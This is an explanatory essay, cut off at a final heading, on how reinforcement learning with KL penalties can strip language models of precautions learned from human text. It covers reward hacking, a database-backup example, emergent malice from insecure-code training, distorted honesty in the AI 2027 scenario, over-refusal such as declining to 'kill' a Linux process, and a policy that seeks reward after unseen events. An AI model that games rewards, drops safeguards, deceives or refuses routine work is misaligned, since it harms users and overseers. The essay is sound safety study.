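# Reinforcement learning and the loss of human conventions in pretrained models

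## What a model inherits from human data and what reward training changes

A large language model learns most of its behaviour by predicting text that people wrote. It picks up many human habits this way, including precautions that people take without being able to explain their purpose. Developers then usually train the model with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more probable, but the score measures only part of what people value. Researchers therefore ask whether reinforcement learning removes useful habits, how it might do so, and how well developers can prevent this by penalising the model for departing from its earlier behaviour. The same questions arise for programs that learn to play games or drive from records of people doing so.

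People face a version of this problem too. Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology, describes the best-known case in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints long excerpts from it. Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that grows well in poor soil. Its bitter varieties contain compounds that release hydrogen cyanide in the body. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the root to separate fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink, but leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of their day.

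Henrich then imagines a mother who examines the procedure critically. She notices that boiling removes the bitter taste and that nobody who eats boiled manioc vomits or falls ill that week, so she drops the remaining steps and spends the time saved on her children. Years later her family develops goitres, nerve damage and paralysis of the legs. Her reasoning was sensible, but taste and short-term health were the wrong things to measure. She was also unlikely to discover this, because the full procedure works in her community and she would hardly ever have seen anyone poisoned. Henrich calls such steps causally opaque because the people who carry them out cannot readily infer what the steps do.

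*Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, a food-safety review, reports that boiling, steaming, baking or frying fresh cassava roots usually leaves half or more of the cyanide, probably because heat disables the plant enzymes that would otherwise break down the toxic compounds. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* describes konzo, a sudden paralysis of the legs that researchers associate with bitter cassava in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It also describes cognitive impairment in children from the same regions who do not have konzo. According to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, people who follow the procedure for preparing cassava explain it by saying "this is our culture". The crop arrived in Africa in the 17th century without that procedure, and shortcuts in preparing it still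 occasionally poison people there.

In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin question whether faith in tradition keeps the procedure alive. Darna Dufour, the researcher whose cyanide measurements Henrich relies on, told them that the days of standing give the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that Tukanoans prefer. The heavy labour comes early, where its benefits are obvious, and the late steps take time but little effort. Mercier and Morin concede that the taste may itself be a product of the tradition. If they are right, a cook who judged by flavour alone would still rest her dough and would protect her family by accident. So a habit with a hidden benefit can survive a test that doesn't measure that benefit, if the habit also improves something the test does measure.

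### How prediction copies a habit without its reason

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large amount of text, split into word fragments called tokens, by adjusting it to give more probability to whichever token actually comes next. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows the result with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush and then went on to mention a governor, a senator, some gambling legislation and a note on the calendar for 2009. It was continuing the text as a web page, because pretraining had only taught it to predict the next token.

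Suppose the text includes manioc recipes, and nine in ten of them call for letting the manioc stand for two days. The model predicts best if it gives that step a 90% probability. Training pushes it toward that probability equally whether the step removes cyanide, improves the crust or does nothing. The text may also include a paper on cyanide chemistry, but the model can predict the recipe without connecting the two. A program that predicts human Go players' next moves, or how human drivers will next turn the wheel, picks up their habits in the same way.

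A model's *imitation prior* is the distribution of behaviour it learns this way, before any reward training. An *inherited habit* is any regular behaviour the model learns from human data. The prior also includes the one recipe in ten that skips the standing. The model learns people's shortcuts along with their precautions, at roughly the rate people take them, so a later reward that favours a shortcut can reinforce something the model already does some of the time.

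Inherited habits are worth keeping for different reasons. A *convention* works because others share it. Driving on the left is safe in Britain because everyone else there does it, and driving on the right would work as well if everyone switched at once. A *precaution* takes extra effort each time and guards against a rare, delayed or unseen loss. Henrich interprets letting manioc stand as a precaution, and copying a database before altering it is another. A *craft standard* is a habit of good work that a simple check of the result does not test. Lambert gives a four-line program for Fibonacci numbers that has no explanation for the next programmer and returns −1 for position −1, where a careful author would have it report an error. It still gets full marks because it passes all three of its tests.

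These differences affect who notices a loss. When a precaution disappears, work usually goes on as before, only faster. A missing craft standard causes problems for whoever has to maintain the work. Agents that have changed together can drop a convention without harm, as Go programs did with some human openings when they learned by *self-play* (reinforcement learning against copies of themselves). But dropping a driving convention would be harmful on a road with human drivers.

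### Training after pretraining

Reinforcement learning trains a system with a score instead of examples. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat set to 70°F. At each moment it observes the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and earns one point if the room is within two degrees of the target. Its *policy*, the rule for choosing an action from what it observes, is random at first. Over many episodes of trial and error, the switching that earned points becomes more frequent, until the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

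That score does not measure fuel use or wear. A thermostat that switched its heater on and off every few seconds could earn every point while ruining the heater. The score is therefore a *narrow reward*, a training score that measures only part of what people value in the behaviour. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system scores well in a way that its designers did not want.

Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from behaviour learned in pretraining rather than from random behaviour. Developers usually put the model through *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) first, training it on example answers with the same next-token objective as in pretraining and no reward. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the standard recipe, used about 10,000 examples for this stage. Developers then apply reinforcement learning in one or both of two forms.

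In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a checking program replaces the reward model. It typically gives 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Tülu 3 405B, which went through SFT, preference training and RLVR, answers the prompt about 2006 with two sentences on Bush and his terms of office, then stops.

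Both rewards are narrow, but in different ways. Human raters can respond to anything they notice while reading, including tone and caution, but they rarely see what happens after someone acts on the answer. An older web version of Lambert's chapter on over-optimisation describes the reward model's score as at best correlated with the chatbot's performance, and says that optimising the score too far makes the chatbot worse. An arithmetic checker makes far fewer mistakes than a reward model, but it checks only the arithmetic.

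### KL divergence and the KL penalty

Because the starting model already has so many abilities, developers often try to keep reward training from moving it too far. They need a measure of distance between two ways of behaving, and the usual choice is the KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of how much more probable P makes them than Q does. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero.

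Suppose a model copies a database before altering it 90% of the time before reward training and 50% of the time afterwards. With the trained model as P and the earlier one as Q, the KL divergence for this decision is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51 nats. With the order reversed, it is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. The gap widens if the trained model never makes the copy. The first divergence is then ln(1/0.1), about 2.3 nats, and the second is infinite because the earlier model often did something to which the trained model gives zero probability.

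A *KL penalty* puts the first of these quantities into the training objective. Training maximises the average reward minus β times KL(trained‖reference), where β sets the strength of the penalty. The *reference policy* is a frozen model, either a copy of the model from which reward training starts or another model that developers choose for comparison. A separate reference model trained on human data is called an *anchor*. With β at 0.1, the penalty for skipping the database copy is 0.23 points of reward. If skipping it raises the average reward by more than that, the trained policy scores higher on this objective than the starting policy.

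The order of the two distributions in the divergence affects how strongly training preserves inherited habits. Lambert shows that SFT amounts to minimising the divergence in the other order, with the example data first, and pretraining uses the same objective on its own text. Imitation therefore heavily penalises a model for never doing what people often do. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning mainly penalises a model for doing what the reference rarely did. Losing a habit adds to this penalty only through the behaviour that replaces it, so the addition is small if the reference already did that fairly often.

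Lambert lists Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 among the reasoning models whose developers dropped the penalty, partly because longer runs needed room to explore and partly because verifiable rewards are less prone to over-optimisation. The second reason addresses wrong rewards, but not rewards that are correct and incomplete, like the one that gave the Fibonacci program full marks.

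### Counting a habit before and after

A researcher can test this by running the model on situations that call for a particular habit, before and after reward training, and counting how often the habit appears. If its share of responses falls, the model has lost some of the habit. The share may also stay the same, or rise if reward training has strengthened the habit. The outcome should depend on whether responses with the habit score better or worse than responses without it, and on the size of β.

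Such a count is cleanest when it compares the model just before reward training with the same model just after it. Many comparisons instead set a pretrained model against a finished chat assistant, which has been through both SFT and reinforcement learning. SFT can destroy habits by itself, so a reader could easily blame the wrong stage. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model was trained to find a route through city streets using compass directions, then tested on left and right. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy per step on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT cut it from the same 80.8% to 1.3%.

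Assistants do not inherit all their habits from human data, and the main example is their refusal of harmful requests. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave harmful queries to three models that had only been pretrained. Llama-3-8B refused 48% of them, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. Some refusal therefore comes from the human data, but it is inconsistent, and the dependable refusal that users meet in chat assistants comes mostly from later training. That training seems to do more than strengthen the inherited refusal. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) located the internal pattern that researchers can use to force a model to refuse or comply, and found that post-training changes it, so the pretrained model's version works poorly in the later model.

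Inherited habits are also harder to separate from trained-in ones because pretraining text is no longer all human. Developers can add refusals to it on purpose, as *Safety Pretraining* (2025) did by turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines the request. Assistant habits can also enter the text as a side effect. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) points out that the developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. Part of that 35% may therefore come from those earlier models.

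If reinforcement learning lowers a refusal rate, then, it has mostly undone earlier training, so the result is weak evidence about what happens to human precautions. A penalty for diverging from the SFT model helps preserve refusals, while a penalty for diverging from a model of ordinary human text would lower the refusal rate toward the pretrained rate. A higher refusal rate is not always better. For example, some chat models in 2023 declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way of stopping a program. Lambert attributes this more to the developers' choice of data and their guidelines for it than to the training method.

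A model is better off without some of the habits it inherits from human data. The Notre Dame essay similarly argues that selection for survival does not favour traditions that are more truthful, more moral or more efficient. One bad habit that language models share with people is judging a treatment more favourably when told of "90% survival" than of "10% mortality". In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) traced such biases to their source by swapping the fine-tuning examples of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Across 32 biases, models that shared a pretrained parent resembled each other more than models that shared only fine-tuning data.

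Their scores also show that comparing a model's habits before and after training can mislead. They measured the tendency to judge valid arguments by whether the conclusion is believable, on a scale from −1 to 1 where positive values mean a human-like bias. With fine-tuning, T5's score went from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. Both pretrained models scored close to zero, yet pretraining did most to determine the biases that appeared later. So when a habit is nearly absent before reward training and jumps afterwards, the training may have brought out something the model had already learned from people.

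## How optimizing a reward changes habits that the reward does not score

Counting how often a habit appears before and after reward training shows how much it changed. For a model trained with a KL penalty, a short calculation can also predict the change, provided training reaches the best policy for the objective. The calculation uses the reference policy, the reward for each output, and the penalty coefficient β, but not the reason people formed the habit.

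### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let p(r) be the probability that the reference policy produces output r, and g(r) the reward for that output. Training looks for the distribution q that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty:

F(q) = Σ q(r) · g(r) − β · Σ q(r) · ln( q(r) / p(r) ).

Now build a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(g(r)/β) and dividing by the total, so that the results add up to one:

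q*(r) = p(r) · exp( g(r)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ p(r) · exp( g(r)/β ).

Solving this for p(r) and substituting it into the objective gives

F(q) = β · ln Z − β · KL(q‖q*).

Z does not depend on q, and KL(q‖q*) is zero when q equals q* and positive otherwise. F is therefore largest at q*.

The best policy is the reference policy with each output reweighted by exp(reward/β). Outputs that earn the same reward keep their relative probabilities. An extra 0.1 of reward multiplies an output's relative probability by about 2.7 when β is 0.1 and by about 148 when β is 0.02.

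In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak and colleagues interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for whole sequences of an agent's steps, so the result covers coding agents as well as single answers.

### How the share of a habit changes

Let s(r) be 1 if output r shows a given habit and 0 if it does not, and write w(r) for the weight exp(g(r)/β). Taking all averages over the reference policy, the habit's share is E[s] before training and E[s·w]/E[w] afterwards. Since E[s·w] equals E[s]·E[w] + Cov(s, w),

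change in share = Cov(s, w) / E[w].

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) derive this identity in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* to bound how far RLVR can change a model's safety. Their s measures whether an answer is safe, but the algebra works for any property of an output, so s can also measure an inherited habit.

The identity has the form of George Price's equation for natural selection, which *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) gives as

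Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E[w · Δz] / w̄.

When Price's equation is used in biology, z is a trait, such as beak length, w is the number of offspring an animal leaves, and the bars mark averages. The covariance term measures selection, the change that comes from long-beaked birds leaving more or fewer young. The remaining term measures transmission, the difference between parents and their offspring. Price's equation is an identity, so it holds whatever caused the change. The KL-penalised objective supplies a formula for w, which turns the equation into a prediction.

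Reweighting has no transmission term, because it changes only how often outputs occur, not what they are like. Cho and colleagues get the same result by assumption. They model a language model as choosing a path through its answer and then filling in the words. They assume that each path has a fixed probability of success and a fixed probability of being safe, so training can change only how often the model takes each path.

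Optimizing a reward makes habits that lower it rarer and habits that raise it more common, while unrelated habits stay as common as before. A narrow reward can therefore strengthen a precaution that improves the score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, lists an extra verification step among the strategies that a model may find by chance and keep because they score better.

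According to Cho and colleagues, training does not change the share of safe answers if safety and success are statistically independent across the reference policy's paths, because the covariance is then zero. Equal average rewards guarantee independence only when each output simply passes or fails. Suppose a reward model gives every cautious answer 0.5, while half of the bold answers get 1 and half get 0. The averages are equal, but at β = 0.1 the average weight of the bold answers is about 74 times that of the cautious ones, because training can keep the bold answers that scored well and discard the rest. Many precautions work by making outcomes less variable, so a graded reward can make them less common even when they don't lower the average reward.

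Where independence fails, Cho and colleagues bound the change by the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the optimum and the reference policy:

|change in share| ≤ √χ², where χ² = E[ ( q*(r)/p(r) − 1 )² ].

The bound depends on how far the whole distribution has moved, not on the habit. A share cannot change by more than 1, so the bound is informative only when χ² is below 1.

### A precaution that slightly lowers the score

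In 90% of its outputs, the model from the earlier example copies a database before altering it. Copying takes time, and the job has a time limit, so the model succeeds in 70% of the outputs that include the copy and 80% of those that leave it out. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. How often the model still makes the copy after training depends on what determines success.

Suppose the limit is a number of steps, so that a given output either always meets it or always exceeds it. Before training, 63% of all outputs include the copy and succeed, and 8% omit it and succeed. As β approaches zero, training removes every failure and keeps the successes in their original proportions, so the copy appears in 0.63/0.71, or 89%, of outputs. However weak the penalty, the habit loses only about one percentage point, because the model can keep it and still earn the full reward by producing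 only outputs that stay within the limit.

Suppose instead that the limit is in minutes and the job runs on a shared server, so whether it finishes in time depends on the later load from other users. Every output that includes the copy now has an expected reward of at most 0.70, and the model can raise its expected reward only by dropping the copy. The odds of including it start at 9 to 1 and shrink by a factor of exp(0.1/β). The share of outputs with the copy falls to 77% at β = 0.1 and to 6% at β = 0.02. At β = 0.1, the chi-squared bound allows a change of up to 0.44, while the actual change is 0.13. At β = 0.02, the bound is 2.8, which is uninformative because a share cannot change by more than 1.

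Suppose omitting the copy also causes a loss that the reward does not measure. In one of every 1,000 omissions, the alteration goes wrong with no copy to restore, and the damage is 1,000 points, an average of one point per omission. Before training, with this loss counted, an output with the copy is worth 0.70 on average, and an output without it is worth 0.80 − 1.00 = −0.20.

| | Outputs with the copy | Average score | Average true value |
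|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Step limit, β near zero | 89% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Shared server, β = 0.1 | 77% | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Shared server, β = 0.02 | 6% | 0.79 | −0.15 |

A developer watching the score sees an improvement in every row. With the step limit, the user also benefits, because the gain in success far outweighs the few extra omissions. But on the shared server, the user loses more as the score rises.

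The reversal does not depend on particular numbers. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the average of one and lowers the average of the other. They describe a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic and bedroom, no choice of rooms that scores higher is worse for the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much. They prove that when robots may also choose their actions at random, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank all policies alike. The theorem shows that a policy change that raises one reward and lowers the other exists, but not that training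 will find it, and for this reason they describe their definition as conservative.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula gives an endpoint, computed over every possible output to one prompt. In practice, developers draw a few outputs per prompt, update the model and draw again. If 1% of outputs show a habit, a batch of eight will contain none of them about 92% of the time, and training cannot reinforce a habit that is missing from the batch. Training can miss rare harms in the same way. Even if the reward penalized losing the database, a run with 100 omissions would include no such loss nine times out of ten.

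Small samples also change habits that should stay the same. In a handful of successful outputs, a harmless habit will be over- or under-represented by chance. The update reinforces this imbalance, and the next batch comes from the altered model. A random reward has no covariance with any habit, so by the formula it should change nothing. Yet *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of how reward training improves reasoning, cites earlier work in which spurious rewards amplified behaviours from pretraining.

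Models appear to lose rare behaviours most. In *What Broke & Why*, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the first attempt by about two points, but the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. The model had become more reliable at its best method and had lost some of the others. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) found a similar pattern in three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. Pretraining had given the models a small set of reasoning strategies, each of which could be elicited with an example or an instruction. During RLVR, the models began to use some of these strategies without prompting. For others, the prompts stopped working before the models had made that change.

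The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all of them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses a result in which training a model to write insecure code for ordinary requests led it to express a desire to harm people. The same code no longer had this effect when the user in the training prompts asked for insecure code. Both experiments trained on example answers, with no reward, but reinforcement learning adjusts the same shared parameters.

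This weakens the guarantee that Cho and colleagues draw from their theory. They argue that a mathematics reward is independent of safety because it is zero outside mathematics. But their objective averages both the reward and the KL penalty over the training prompts alone, so it does not constrain answers to harmful requests that never occur in training. Those answers depend on how changes made for mathematics carry over. Cho and colleagues measured little change in harmful answers after RLVR, but the penalty probably explains little of this result. They set β to 0.0001 for their smaller model. At that value, a habit that lowered the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, as in the shared server example, would fall from 90% to 0.04% at the optimum. They also stopped training early, so their models probably never came near that optimum.

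A reward can leave open what a model should do when circumstances change, even on familiar tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) put ratings out of ten in front of film reviews. They rewarded GPT-2, a small early language model, for continuing positively when the rating was above six and negatively otherwise. In training, the word "review" appeared beside the rating only when the rating was high, so a model could earn full reward by using either the number or the word. The researchers then separated the two cues and repeated the test with other pairs.

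The models tended to rely on whichever cue was easier to detect in the pretrained model's representations. Correcting a misleading cue took more evidence when the proper one was harder to detect. Counterexamples in 1% of the training prompts were enough for one pair and 5% for the ratings, while a task that depended on counting spaces needed 50%. Cruz and colleagues tested one pair of cues at a time and discarded runs that failed to learn the basic task, so the percentages may not carry over to large models, but the ambiguity does. If every irreplaceable database in training has "production" in its name, and the model is rewarded for copying such databases, it earns the same reward whether it is taking care with irreplaceable data or responding to the word.

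Many developers use no KL penalty, so there is no β to put in the formula. A simplified model of training can be used instead. According to *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*, some policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of high-scoring actions step by step, behave like a population under selection. Each output's share grows at a rate proportional to the gap between its reward and the average. After training for a time t, the shares are proportional to p(r) · exp(t · g(r)), the same expression as before with t in place of 1/β. In this model, the shared-server habit falls to 77% at t = 10 and 6% at t = 50, and keeps falling towards zero until the developers stop training. A KL penalty would halt the fall at a level set by β.

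### Selection among human behaviours, or new strategies

Reweighting multiplies probabilities that the reference policy already has, which fits the view that reward training mostly selects among behaviours learned in pretraining. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, of the AI company Anthropic, defend a version of this view that they call the persona selection model. In their account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training refines one of these, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with.

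They argue that later training teaches a model little that is new. A pretrained model can already write good code but often writes poor code, because its pretraining text contains plenty of it. Later training then gets the model to write the good code. They acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. Language models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, as this view would predict, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to have gained new abilities.

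They also argue that adapting an existing character is the easiest way to fit the training data. They reason that the people a pretrained model simulates already pursue goals in varied circumstances, and that a helpful person could plausibly have written the answers developers reward. They compare this to evolution, which turned one ancestral forelimb into arms, wings and flippers. Studies of models' internal workings offer some support. In one, under 1% of the features researchers identified were specific to the model after later training.

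A reward may change habits it does not score partly because those habits occur together with the rewarded ones in people. For example, programmers who skip backups may also be the ones who skip tests and hide mistakes. Rewarding outputs that skip the backup could then make a model more likely to do the other two, even if neither affects the score. Similarly, a reward for patient work could preserve precautions that it never measures.

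Marks and colleagues do not accept the strictest form of the view, that later training only conditions a predictor on new evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) had linked that idea to the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty. In their counterexample, a user promises to give a harmless task if a coin lands heads and to ask for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. Asked to continue the text with the result of the toss, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave heads an 88% probability and tails 1%. Over many such texts, the pretrained model behind it typically gave each side about 50%. A model that only predicted text should not favour either side.

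In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *the persona selection model*, one reader objected that the theory explains results too easily. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, the reader argued, so the theory's supporters would also have counted it in the theory's favour if training on insecure code had left the model benign. A co-author replied that only the comparison with the original model matters. Insecure code is stronger evidence of malice than secure code, so training on it should make malice more common, even if malice remains rare. The reader's request for predictions made in advance still seems fair.

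The opposing view is that strong reward training builds strategies outside the range of human behavior. The forum post *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* imagines a model that has learned to predict rude Larry, polite Bob and clever, honest Alice. Supervised fine-tuning makes Larry's answers less likely. Weak reinforcement learning may look much the same, but the post argues that under enough optimization pressure the model adopts whatever behavior earns reward, whether or not any of the three would do it. As evidence, it cites that a model's written reasoning can become harder to read and less faithful under heavy reinforcement learning, which should not happen if training only made the model more like Alice. The post does not specify how much training this takes. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their theory predicts anything about written reasoning, because a model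 might treat it as the Assistant's thoughts or as working space.

Networks that began with random weights learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning, without any human games. These networks had no human behaviour to select from, so their strategies must have come from the reward and the rules.

A language model starts with human behaviour, but the formula does not confine it there. The model gives some probability, however tiny, to every string of text, so reweighting can in principle promote any of them. Making a one-in-a-million strategy certain adds about 13.8 nats of KL divergence. At β = 0.1 the resulting penalty is 1.38 points, more than a pass-or-fail reward can offset. At β = 0.02 it is 0.28 points, which a good enough strategy could offset if training ever samples it.

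*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) supports a position between the two. The researchers pretrained models on step-by-step simplification problems and varied how often simplifying steps followed one another in sustained chains. After reinforcement learning, models that had seen such chains found more advanced strategies earlier and used them more than models that had seen about as many simplifying steps without the chaining. Reinforcement learning assembled the finished strategy from fragments learned in pretraining, rather than drawing out a strategy the pretrained model already had.

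If training selects, an experienced reviewer knows what to look for, because a lost precaution gives way to a shortcut that some people also take. The replacement may have no human precedent if training builds. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, combines the two ideas. In it, heavy training gradually distorts the Assistant, for example by stretching what "honest" means until honesty no longer gets in the way of the task. When a commenter on LessWrong raised the scenario, one of the Anthropic authors asked whether the result would still descend from the Assistant while resembling no character in the pretraining text, as a mammal's forelimb may look nothing like its ancestor's. Marks and colleagues expect the case for pure elicitation to weaken as developers scale up later training. Their impression, which they did not measure, was that their model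 had not become a worse guide during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

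## What a KL penalty toward human behaviour can and cannot guarantee

How well a KL penalty protects a particular precaution depends on the order of the two distributions in the divergence and on how accurately the reference policy represents human behaviour.

### What each direction of the divergence protects

Researchers call the usual penalty, KL(trained‖reference), the *reverse* divergence, and KL(reference‖trained) the *forward* divergence. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image-generating models, points out that an output the trained model never produces adds zero to the reverse divergence. The forward divergence grows without limit as the trained model's probability of producing any one output that the reference produces falls to zero.

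The reverse divergence guards better against new behaviour. If the reference deletes a production database in one output in 100,000 and the trained model does so in one in 100, the reverse divergence is 0.059 nats, while the forward divergence is only 0.010.

The comparison goes the other way when a model drops a precaution. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that restricting a distribution to one part of itself gives a reverse KL divergence of minus the logarithm of that part's share. So if a share *a* of the reference's outputs include a precaution, a model that drops it has a reverse divergence of −ln(1 − a) nats. If the trained model still takes the precaution in a share *b* of its outputs, *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the forward divergence is at least a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). The table compares the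 two divergences for a model that has cut the precaution to one output in a million.

| Reference outputs with the precaution | Reverse divergence (nats) | Forward divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 12.1 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.08 |

A precaution against a rare loss can still be a common habit, and the reverse KL penalty for dropping it depends on how common it is. If nearly every household lets its manioc stand for two days, the penalty for skipping that step is large, but it is almost zero if only a careful minority take the precaution. At β = 0.1, losing a 1% habit lowers the reward by 0.001 points. The forward divergence becomes infinite only when the habit's probability is exactly zero, and it grows slowly before then. Making the 1% habit 10,000 times rarer adds only 0.08 nats, about eight times the reverse divergence.

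Developers mostly use the reverse KL penalty, partly because an algorithm can estimate it from the outputs of the model being trained (*Beyond Mode Collapse*, 2026). *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the reverse and forward penalties while training a small Qwen3 model on mathematics. The reverse penalty worked better, probably because the forward penalty kept the model's answers more varied than mathematics needs. A mathematics score doesn't measure precautions, so the comparison doesn't show which penalty preserves them better.

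The optimum under a forward penalty helps to answer that. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive it for finite rewards and a reference that sometimes produces the highest-scoring output. The best policy gives output r the probability

β · p(r) / (Λ − g(r)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the shared-server example, the reference copies the database 90% of the time. At β = 0.1, the forward penalty keeps the copy in 68% of outputs and the reverse penalty in 77%. At β = 0.02, the forward penalty keeps 18% and the reverse 6%. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the forward penalty keeps 0.9% and the reverse keeps practically nothing.

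As the penalty's weight β shrinks, the share of outputs that include the precaution falls in proportion to β under a forward KL penalty and exponentially in 1/β under a reverse one. A weak penalty in either direction therefore loses nearly all of the precaution, though the forward penalty leaves a trace that further training could revive. Developers may also not know which penalty they are using. GX-Chen and colleagues note that some algorithms, including the widely used GRPO, may have estimated the forward divergence by accident when their designers intended the reverse.

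### Why an honest imitator leaves room for inhuman acts

These calculations treat the reference as human behaviour, but in practice it is a model's estimate of human behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the difference between the two can make the penalty ineffective.

If the reference policy copies a trusted person exactly, any policy at a finite reverse KL divergence from it never does anything that person would never do. Other measures of distance, such as total variation distance, lack this property. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a cap on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise reward, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted person.

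Their first objection is that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two towns each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other. Suppose an engineer never deletes a production database, and an imitator trained on her work gives deletion a probability of 0.5%. KL(engineer‖imitator) is only 0.005 nats. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it, yet KL(agent‖engineer) is infinite because the agent sometimes deletes a database. Training the imitator reduces only KL(engineer‖imitator), and a small value there does not limit KL(agent‖engineer), the divergence that matters.

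A better imitator would not simply remove the 0.5%, because in a new situation a well-calibrated predictor has to leave some probability on actions the person would never take. Its data cannot rule them out. To show how an optimizer can use that probability, Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised predictor that uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that might be generating the person's actions. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more, and then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the data.

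Any program that predicts the person well can be modified to stop imitating them and pursue high reward once event E has happened. If E has never happened, the old and new programs have made identical predictions, so no data can be evidence for one over the other. The new program's only disadvantage is its extra length, Δ bits, which covers a description of E, a description of the reward, a number that determines when the search for a high-reward plan stops, and a small constant for the search procedure.

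Every program has a twin, at most Δ bits longer, that behaves identically until E and then pursues high reward, so after E the imitator gives at least 2^−Δ of its probability to pursuing high reward. An agent that always pursues high reward after E therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. If Δ is 30 bits, that is 21 nats in total, however long the agent continues. The agent can also imitate perfectly until E occurs, which leaves all the KL it is allowed for that moment. By their Theorem 1, for any simple event that has not yet happened, some policy earns close to the maximum reward afterwards with a small KL divergence from the imitator, whatever the person would have done.

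More human data helps very slowly. The amount of data does not appear in the bound, and affects it only indirectly: with more data, more simple events have already occurred, so the next new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event of your past month with the simplest one of your second month of life. They add that developers of self-driving cars still encounter new road conditions after collecting enormous datasets.

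The theorem shows that such a policy exists within the KL limit, but training may not find it. The danger also depends on whether the agent can discover the high-reward plan and whether that plan is harmful. Still, the penalty gives weak protection to precautions against rare events, because the situations that call for them are often missing from the data. For an emergency that nobody in the training text handles, the reference model spreads its probability over careful responses and many others, so reward training can favour any of them with little KL penalty.

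### A teacher that learned to say nothing

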